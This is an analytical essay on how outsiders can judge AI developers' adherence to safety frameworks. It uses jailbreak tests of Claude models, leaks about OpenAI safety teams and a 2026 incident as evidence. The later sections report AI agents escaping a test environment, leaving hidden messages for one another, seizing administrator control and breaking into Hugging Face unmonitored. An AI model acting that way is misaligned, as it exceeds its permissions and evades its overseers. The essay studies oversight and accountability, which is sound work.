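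Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave wrote that once the team got past the filter on questions, that filter flagged none of their later questions, and that the filter on answers gave them little trouble. Mowshowitz doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate, and he includes no reply from Anthropic.

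Six hours doesn't sound like much persistence, so this result fits badly with the word "robust". But Anthropic had narrowed its claim in advance. *Activating ASL-3 protections* said that the company expected people to discover new jailbreaks, and that it did not aim to prevent non-universal ones or to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts. At first its classifiers covered only biological weapons, so they would not have been built to block chemistry questions in a test.

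Anthropic was also mainly concerned with "highly effective" universal jailbreaks. In its separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic defines these as ones that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. To refute Anthropic's claim, FAR.AI would need to have checked how accurate the answers were as well as how many it received.

Mowshowitz calls the jailbreak a miss, but he thinks the safeguards were meant to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect, since a determined attacker would always get through. If he is right, FAR.AI showed that one layer was weaker than Anthropic had hoped, but not that Anthropic had failed to build the others.

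### Amazon and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded on 12 June by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had claimed that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It had never claimed that the safeguards were perfect, and it thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The Amazon technique was narrow, so it didn't contradict these claims.

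Anthropic first said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Eighteen days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers very little, but this comparison is Anthropic's own. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

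The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* is less favourable, noting that the safeguards "were supposed to block that type of use". Anthropic doesn't really deny this. It says it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak reached only this margin. Someone who accepts this explanation can still count the bypass as a failure of the safeguard, though not a dangerous one.

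Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The current proposal has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The scale would help people judge how dangerous a jailbreak is, but not whether the developer had kept its promises.

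### What a real contradiction requires

The tester has to use the same version of the model as the developer, which can be difficult. In October 2025, ChatGPT moved free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. A free user who asked 20 questions in one sitting might have put half of them to GPT-5-mini, which was far easier to jailbreak. Safeguards also change. Anthropic added a new classifier before it restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so a test after that date is weak evidence of how the safeguards worked on 9 June.

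The settings also have to match. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new evaluation, but this was "without production safeguards", so an outsider who got a much lower figure from the public version would not have contradicted OpenAI. The tester's user account can also affect the result. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and a tester who sends hundreds of questions about weapons might well be flagged. That tester could then find the model safer than a new user would.

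For an outside test to contradict a developer's claim, both must also use the same definitions. Anthropic's 2025 definition of a highly effective universal jailbreak requires success on most questions in a domain, while FAR.AI now requires more than three quarters. If a technique worked on 60% of questions, the two could honestly disagree about whether it was universal.

Tests also need an agreed definition of success. Franco (2026), who heads an AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Automated judges picked out the apparent successes, and a panel of three other models then voted on each one. Franco warns that tests with a single judge report too many successes because they count borderline answers.

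A result should also be repeatable, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. NBC News withheld its prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models. That was responsible, but it prevented other outsiders from repeating the test. A tester can partly solve this by giving the method to a second laboratory in confidence.

Finally, there have to be enough trials. GPT-5 refused all 20 of NBC News' requests, which sounds conclusive. But if a jailbreak works with probability *p*, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. For *p* = 0.14 this is

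0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a jailbreak success rate on GPT-5 as high as 14%, which would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Why a jailbreak is weak evidence of a breach

OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised robust safeguards and a process for monitoring, testing and repairing them. Neither company promised that nobody would ever bypass its safeguards, so a single harmful answer doesn't break either promise.

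Jailbreaks are also too common to reveal much about whether a developer followed its framework. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testers find a jailbreak within a month in 99 of 100 models whose developers neglected their frameworks, and in 95 of 100 whose developers followed them. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, so learning that a jailbreak exists should barely change anyone's mind about adherence.

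How long testers take to find a universal jailbreak is more informative than whether they find one. If they find one within a day for 40 of the 100 neglectful developers' models but only 10 of the 100 careful developers' models, such a quick result is four times as likely when the developer is neglectful. This is why the six hours FAR.AI took matter more than the fact that it succeeded.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

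| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The test supports Anthropic's claim about Fable 5, at least against the attacks FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI cautions that this is "not a certificate of safety", because a skilled attacker could do better than its automated toolkit. The low figures for Grok and Gemini are harder to excuse, because FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence already in use at other companies. It would be hard to argue that safeguards someone can break for $58 are sufficient for a model that could help with a serious attack. But xAI and Google decide for themselves what is sufficient, so the result is better evidence that their safeguards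 are inadequate than that they broke their frameworks.

### When a failed safeguard becomes strong evidence

A test is much more damaging when the developer has published a number. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If a tester tried that technique on the same classifier ten times and succeeded once, this would prove little, because a classifier that blocks exactly 99% of attempts would let at least one through about one time in ten. Five successes in 100 attempts would mean that Anthropic's figure is almost certainly wrong, because the same classifier would let that many through only about one time in 300. The tester would need the Amazon report, though, to be sure of using the same technique.

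A wrong figure is still not necessarily a breach, because Anthropic might have made an honest mistake or measured the rate on easier examples. A wrong figure is a breach if the framework itself contains the number. xAI's 2025 framework came close to this by setting a 5% limit on how often a model could answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If that limit applied under attack, a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of such questions would put the model far over it.

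A test can also show that a promised safeguard is missing. Gleave wrote that his team at first thought Opus 4 had no filter on its answers, because none of the early answers triggered one. A missing filter would have been far worse for Anthropic than any jailbreak, since the company had said it was there. The team later triggered the filter, which shows why testers should keep testing before they report that a safeguard doesn't exist.

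Outsiders can also usefully test whether a developer keeps its promises to repair problems. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat, and its policy required rapid remediation. An outsider can report a serious jailbreak, keep proof of the date, and try it again two months later. If it still works just as well, that is decent evidence that Anthropic isn't following its process, and better evidence than the original jailbreak, because a company that follows its process should usually have fixed the problem by then.

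### What outsiders can't test

A tester who gets a harmful answer learns only that the immediate safeguards failed. Anthropic also uses monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards, and OpenAI may ban users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. Outside testers rarely learn whether the company detected them. If it does nothing, it may have missed the attack, or recognised the tester as a researcher and left the account alone.

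Protection against the theft of model weights is even harder to check. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. An outsider can't legally try to steal the weights to find out whether these controls work.

Outsiders also can't test models that developers don't give them access to. Anthropic gave only a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. OpenAI never publicly released the version of o3 that it said had scored over 25%. Fortune reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Anyone could test Sol afterwards, but outsiders had to rely on what OpenAI and its chosen investigators disclosed about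 the stronger model.

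## OpenAI's safety teams: staffing changes and leaks as evidence

Employees see much of what outside testers can't, and several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have talked about it, mostly after leaving. Many of their complaints stem from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

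### The computing pledge

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to 20%. About six unnamed people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI gave it far less in its regular quarterly budgets and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. An earlier account, summarised by OODA Loop, relied on one team member. Leike had also written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

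Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One said the team had been short from the beginning. The sources probably would not have differed on this if they had coordinated their accounts, so their agreement that there was a shortage is more convincing.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X that "we need to keep elevating our safety work" and said they would put more emphasis on testing models in development. They didn't dispute the shortage. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of computing power was 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

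It is hard to say whether this broke the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI might have meant 5% a year for four years, in which case the team should have had about 4% by the time it closed, ten months in. Or it might have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth, which would fit the New Yorker's figure.

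OpenAI could still technically meet its pledge. The four years don't end until July 2027, and because OpenAI promised the computing to the effort, it could count similar research by other teams. OpenAI has also grown so much since 2023 that a fifth of the computing it had then would be a small part of what it has now. But a company that took the pledge seriously would surely have told the team how much computing to expect, and there is strong evidence that OpenAI neglected the pledge in its first year.

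The pledge is better evidence of how OpenAI treats a promise with no agreed way to measure whether it was kept than of whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, because the pledge was not part of one.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, tried to revive the pledge in court. He sued in May 2025 and explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in the state until it took several safety measures, including reinstating the 20%. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint that September in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because Hunt had not shown that OpenAI had injured him or was about to, but it let him amend most of his claims. In October OpenAI again argued that he had no grounds for an injunction, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds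 For Injunction* (2025). The September order does not address whether OpenAI kept its pledge, and none of Hunt's five legal claims was for a broken promise.

### Closed teams and empty posts

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, is cautiously open to the change, though he thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may catch problems sooner than a separate team would.

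They may also lose the ability to secure resources for their work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. A researcher who reports to the head of a product team may find it even harder to get time for work that delays the product. To tell whether the work continued, an outsider would need to know who took over each project and how much time and computing power they got.

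OpenAI later closed two more groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, and moved staff to other teams. Neither had a role in the four steps that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out for a release, so closing them did not breach the framework, though it may have been unwise.

The same test applies to an empty post. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026. Despite the job's title, the framework could run without a head of preparedness, because OpenAI gives the decisions in those four steps to its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership.

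If Larch, the imaginary company, had promised that its head of security would approve every release, and it released a model while it had no head of security or deputy, the job advertisement and the release date would together be strong evidence of a breach. Without such a promise, a vacancy shows only that the company had fewer people to do the work. There is no public evidence linking the vacancy at OpenAI to GPT-5.3-Codex's missing safeguards, though a critic might blame it because the model came out in the same month as Scandinaro's appointment. OpenAI's own explanation was about the wording of its framework.

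Outsiders can also miss changes in the posts that matter. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. Her appointment had attracted far less attention than the end of the Superalignment team.

### Two reports of rushed testing

Unlike job advertisements, unnamed sources can describe what staff did. Two press reports are especially relevant to OpenAI's framework. In 2024, the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o in an article the Sun Journal also carried. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) quotes the opening paragraphs of the Financial Times report.

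| | Washington Post, 2024 | Financial Times, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a launch date | Staff and outside groups got days for tests that used to get months |
| Unnamed sources | Three critics, and a member of the team that ran the tests | Eight |
| How close they were | "Familiar with the matter"; one said "we" had failed | "Familiar with OpenAI's testing processes"; the article also quotes a current tester |
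| What OpenAI conceded | The single week, and that the timing was "squeezed" | That it tests some intermediate versions of models |
| Most relevant promise | Review by the Safety Advisory Group | Tests on specially trained versions of a model |

The Post's central claim is about as well supported as an anonymously sourced report can be, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it. Fortune (2024) reported from its own sources that staff had nine days. Nine days could be a working week plus the weekends on either side, so both reports may be right.

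The Post's sources disagreed about whether a week of testing was adequate. One critic said, "We basically failed at the process." The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he also said "this (was) just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. Critics often repeat the claim that the process failed as if the representative had confirmed it, but he confirmed only how long the tests took.

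Testing for only one week did not in itself break a promise. OpenAI had told the White House that it would test before release, and it did. Its framework at the time called for specialist human evaluators and outside auditors if the risks were high enough, but set no minimum time. The short schedule is more troubling for the Safety Advisory Group's review, which is supposed to inform the release decision. The preparedness team warned the group in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results. A hurried review still complies with a rule that requires a review, unless it was too hurried for anyone to act on.

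According to the representative, the preparedness team and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. The Post does not say that anyone else confirmed this. If the account is accurate, it weakens the most damaging detail in the article, that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, because the company could still have changed which version it launched even if the launch date was fixed.

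The Financial Times report had more sources, but less of it was confirmed. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR had 15 days to test early versions of o3, which OpenAI released that same month. This supports the general claim that testing time had fallen from months to days, but 15 days is much longer than the shortest times in the report.

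Testing time is also an imperfect measure of thoroughness. OpenAI said it had automated much of its testing, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If a program can run in an afternoon the tests that took a team three weeks, a company can finish sooner without cutting any tests, but reading transcripts and following up on odd results are harder to speed up.

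A less prominent part of the report is more relevant to whether OpenAI followed its framework. In the framework at the time, OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models that were fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentions a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that could solve a biological task, but gives no such results for newer models.

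OpenAI probably broke its framework if it did not run these tests on o3-mini, no matter how many months it spent on others, but it probably didn't if it ran them and kept the results private. OpenAI replied that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it follows best practice. That may describe the industry fairly, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its own promise.

A former technical employee also says in the report that testing checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, is bad practice. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Both agree that OpenAI tests checkpoints, and an outsider could settle their disagreement by running the same tests on a checkpoint and the released model, if OpenAI provided the checkpoint.

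### Who talks, and who doesn't

Eight sources are much better evidence than three only if they learned what they know separately. Suppose a person is three times as likely to tell a reporter that testing was rushed if it was than if it wasn't. Two independent sources would then give a likelihood ratio of nine, and eight would give more than 6,500. If all eight heard it from the same manager, the ratio is still about three. Newspapers rarely explain how their sources know one another, so readers should treat eight sources as better than three without multiplying their likelihood ratios.

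People who talk to reporters are also not a random sample. Suppose five members of a 25-person team think its testing is inadequate. If four of them and one of the other 20 talk to a reporter, 80% of the reporter's sources will be critical, although 80% of the team is satisfied.

Departures are similarly hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year. It named eight of them and interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April. Half is a lot, but people leave for many reasons, and some of these researchers went to Anthropic, a competitor. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of OpenAI's other technical staff who left in the same period.

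OpenAI's exit agreements distorted the sample in the other direction. Until May 2024, departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention that promise. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. This is good evidence that he believed what he said, though he could still have been mistaken.

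These terms meant that outsiders could learn very little from the silence of people who left before May 2024, since some had no complaints and others had a great deal of money at stake. Altman then said that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the terms, that OpenAI had never used them to take back anyone's equity, and that it was changing its paperwork. The silence of people who left later should be somewhat more informative, although they may still have confidentiality agreements, shares in the company or friends there.

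### Leaked documents and leaked opinions

The exit terms became public because Vox obtained the agreement. Altman could say he hadn't known about the clause, but he could not say that a disgruntled employee had misremembered it. By contrast, a current tester told the Financial Times that OpenAI's shorter testing was "reckless". The comment shows that someone close to the work was worried, but it does not identify a test that OpenAI skipped, and OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove the charge.

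A document still may not show what a company did. The exit agreement established that OpenAI had the power to take back equity, but not that it ever did so. A leaked test plan would show which tests staff intended to run, but not whether they ran them, and a leaked draft might contain a rule that the company never adopted.

Some documents also only record opinions. The New Yorker drew on memos by Sutskever, one of which begins with a list of what he considered Altman's patterns of behaviour, the first being "Lying". If the memo is genuine, it proves that Sutskever made the accusation at the time, which is better evidence than a recollection years later, but it doesn't prove that Altman lied. Tech Brew doesn't say whether the figure of 1% to 2% for Superalignment came from a document or an interview. A page from OpenAI's computing budget would be much stronger evidence than a former employee's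 estimate.

Leaks are most useful for judging adherence when they are specific enough to check, whether they come from documents or people. The claim that the tests took one week came from people, and OpenAI confirmed it. The ideal leak to support a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would be the dated minutes of a Safety Advisory Group meeting.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, was unusually well placed to know whether the company followed its safety framework, because he had led the drafting of the current version and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

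Robinson argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing problems after it releases systems, and that this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models improve. He cites the July attack on Hugging Face. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

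These are mainly criticisms of OpenAI and of whether its framework is adequate. In the passages that Mowshowitz and the news reports quote, Robinson writes that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", and he doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular rule.

The person who led the drafting of the framework criticised OpenAI publicly but didn't allege a breach. That is some evidence that there wasn't one, since a clear breach would have made his case stronger. But he may owe OpenAI confidentiality about what he saw, and he may sincerely think that breaches matter less than culture. He had also overseen the safety reports himself, so alleging that one was false or incomplete would have reflected on him.

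His description of the culture has some support from inside the company. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Achiam's agreement is more persuasive than another former employee's would be, because he had more to lose by saying so. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended releasing models step by step as "a massive success".

Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests. Robinson could answer that one good decision doesn't make a safe culture, but the cancellation does count against the idea that OpenAI always puts the launch first. The article also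 mentions that Robinson had hired a public relations firm, which may explain how well he timed and presented his criticism but has little bearing on whether he is right.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, so counting the four exits as a single protest would be a mistake.

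If the dismissals make staff more afraid of being caught, reporters will probably get fewer documents and more opinions, because copying a file usually leaves a trace, while telling a reporter that testing felt rushed may not. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but that protection doesn't cover giving documents to a newspaper.

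## The Hugging Face breach: an incident as evidence of a crossed threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The accident revealed more about OpenAI's internal testing than any leak had. Critics argued that a model capable of this had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI rated a model Critical in September, but it was not the one behind the breach.

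### The dated record

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models have to exploit software flaws. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that can act through software tools. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. But the agents found ways to leave messages for one another in an internal software service and to reach the internet through it.

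| Date (2026) | Event | First official disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an unrelated research run find exposed Hugging Face logins and use them to create pages there | August |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop | August |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal service, and take it offline | August |
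| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents are back on the internet within a day | 21 July, without the dates |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert | August |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own investigation with the breach | 21 July |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

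When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true but flattering, because the alert came six days after the breach ended, and agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

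### Which model did what

OpenAI first said that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to launch. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it had never intended to release it.

| Model | Part in the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's public cyber rating |
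|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Did most of it | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards | Repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data | High |
| Another internal model, from Astra's family | None, but it took administrator control of OpenAI systems on 19 July | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | None, according to OpenAI | Critical |

We therefore can't tell from Astra's rating whether the model behind the breach was Critical. OpenAI's statement that Astra "was not involved" is consistent with its report, although a model closely related to Astra attacked OpenAI six days after the breach ended. That model had the same origins as Astra but different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

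### The definition of Critical

OpenAI gives two conditions in its Preparedness Framework, and a model that meets either one is Critical in cybersecurity:

- With tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- It can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

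OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

An incident can be unusually direct evidence about a threshold like Larch's, which was the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. A Larch model that did this by accident would have crossed the threshold even if it had failed on all ten practice networks. A real break-in proves that the model could break into that network at least once, though the network may have been poorly defended.

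### The case that the threshold had been crossed

Fortune published the critics' case on 25 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought "a plain reading" led to the same conclusion, because the model had spent a weekend trying different attacks and combining zero-days (flaws unknown to the defender) without human help. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

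Johnston was also unsure whether his reading was right, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. A model might have to show that it could exploit the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system.

The August report strengthens this doubt. The kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public, so it wasn't a zero-day. The zero-days in the report were in Hugging Face's systems and the software service that OpenAI used. That is impressive, but it falls short of "many" critical systems.

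But the doubt applies only to the first condition, because the second doesn't mention severity. In August, OpenAI came close to conceding that the second was met. Its technical report said the incident showed that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the report, described "dangerous actions that no human directed". The framework gives attacks with new zero-days as an example of a novel operation, and the agents found and used several.

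There are reasonable objections to this reading too:

- **Numbers.** The definition refers to a model, but about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, found that agents working together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone.
- **Luck.** The agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins that other people had left exposed on the internet.
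- **Skill.** OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates only High. The main difference may have been persistence rather than hacking ability.

None of these is decisive. A criminal with the model could also run 700 copies, real attackers routinely use exposed passwords, and a persistent model is more likely to finish an attack. The research model probably met the second condition. At least, OpenAI had little basis for ruling that out, and the same uncertainty had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

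### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether the models had reached Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a thorough review. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from this response about whether the models reached Critical, because a company five days into an investigation would probably have said the same thing either way.

OpenAI's later silence about the research model's rating is harder to excuse. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. In the technical report, it says its remedies have gone through this process, but it gives the research model no rating. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model OpenAI has designated Critical. So OpenAI had not rated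 the research model Critical, and it doesn't explain why.

### The attorneys general's letter

In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers.

The letter adds little evidence about the breach. The attorneys general say their account is "[b]ased on public reporting", and they cite Reuters, the BBC and Tom's Hardware as well as statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Some of the most damaging details, such as cases of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, come from Reuters, so the letter is not independent evidence for them.

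The letter doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework either. But it asks OpenAI to keep documents that include policies on safe testing and staff concerns about safeguards. These could eventually show what OpenAI knew before the breach, which no press report can establish.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all tests in which its models attempt advanced hacking until it could run them safely. Their caution is understandable, but OpenAI uses these tests to find out whether a model has reached its Critical threshold, and a long stop would make that harder to determine.

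### Astra's rating

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September it was confident enough to give Astra that rating.

OpenAI's evidence for the rating came from deliberate testing. Experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. These attacks are much closer to the severe exploits Johnston had in mind than anything in the Hugging Face report. OpenAI's explanation of the rating closely follows the first condition, though it leaves out the words "all severity levels".

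OpenAI's September rating shows that the company was close to the threshold that summer, but it doesn't prove that the critics were right in July, because they were talking about a different model.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI stopped work on the research model. By 23 July it had shut down the model's family and locked away the weights, apart from one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. If the model was Critical, OpenAI did what the clause requires within five days of discovering the breach, though it presented these steps as a response to the incident.

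The weeks before are more doubtful. By 6 July OpenAI's security staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service through a flaw its maker didn't know about. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed the tests the next day. The takeover should have prompted someone to ask whether the model was Critical, though it doesn't prove that anyone knew, because one piece of software is a modest target. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on whether it should have acted sooner. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have".

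With Astra, OpenAI slowed development but didn't stop it:

- On 7 August it paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but some Astra training was continuing.
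- On 28 August it restarted the large run. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model.

Critics could call this a breach, since OpenAI never fully halted development, but the clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its Critical standards, and it doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

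Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on when it finished writing its standards. It said on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. If these amounted to a Critical standard and were ready by 7 August, the work it allowed to continue was probably within the rules. If OpenAI was still writing them, it needed to argue that the clause didn't apply while Critical was only a possibility. That argument would be weak, because OpenAI had treated a possible High as High in February. The public record doesn't show when OpenAI finished the standards.

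### Long-range autonomy

The breach also reopened the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that a High model needs safeguards against misalignment only if it also has long-range autonomy. Johnston told Fortune that the model behind the breach "clearly" had such autonomy, and asked, "where are the safeguards now".

OpenAI answers part of his question in its August accounts. Before the breach, it monitored the chains of thought of most coding agents its staff used and in many training runs, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

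On OpenAI's reading of its framework, a lack of autonomy can no longer excuse missing safeguards for a model like this. OpenAI could still argue that the requirement covers only "large-scale internal deployment", and that few employees used the research model. But METR says OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. It is hard to see why 20 employees with one agent each should count as a larger deployment than thousands of unmonitored agents.

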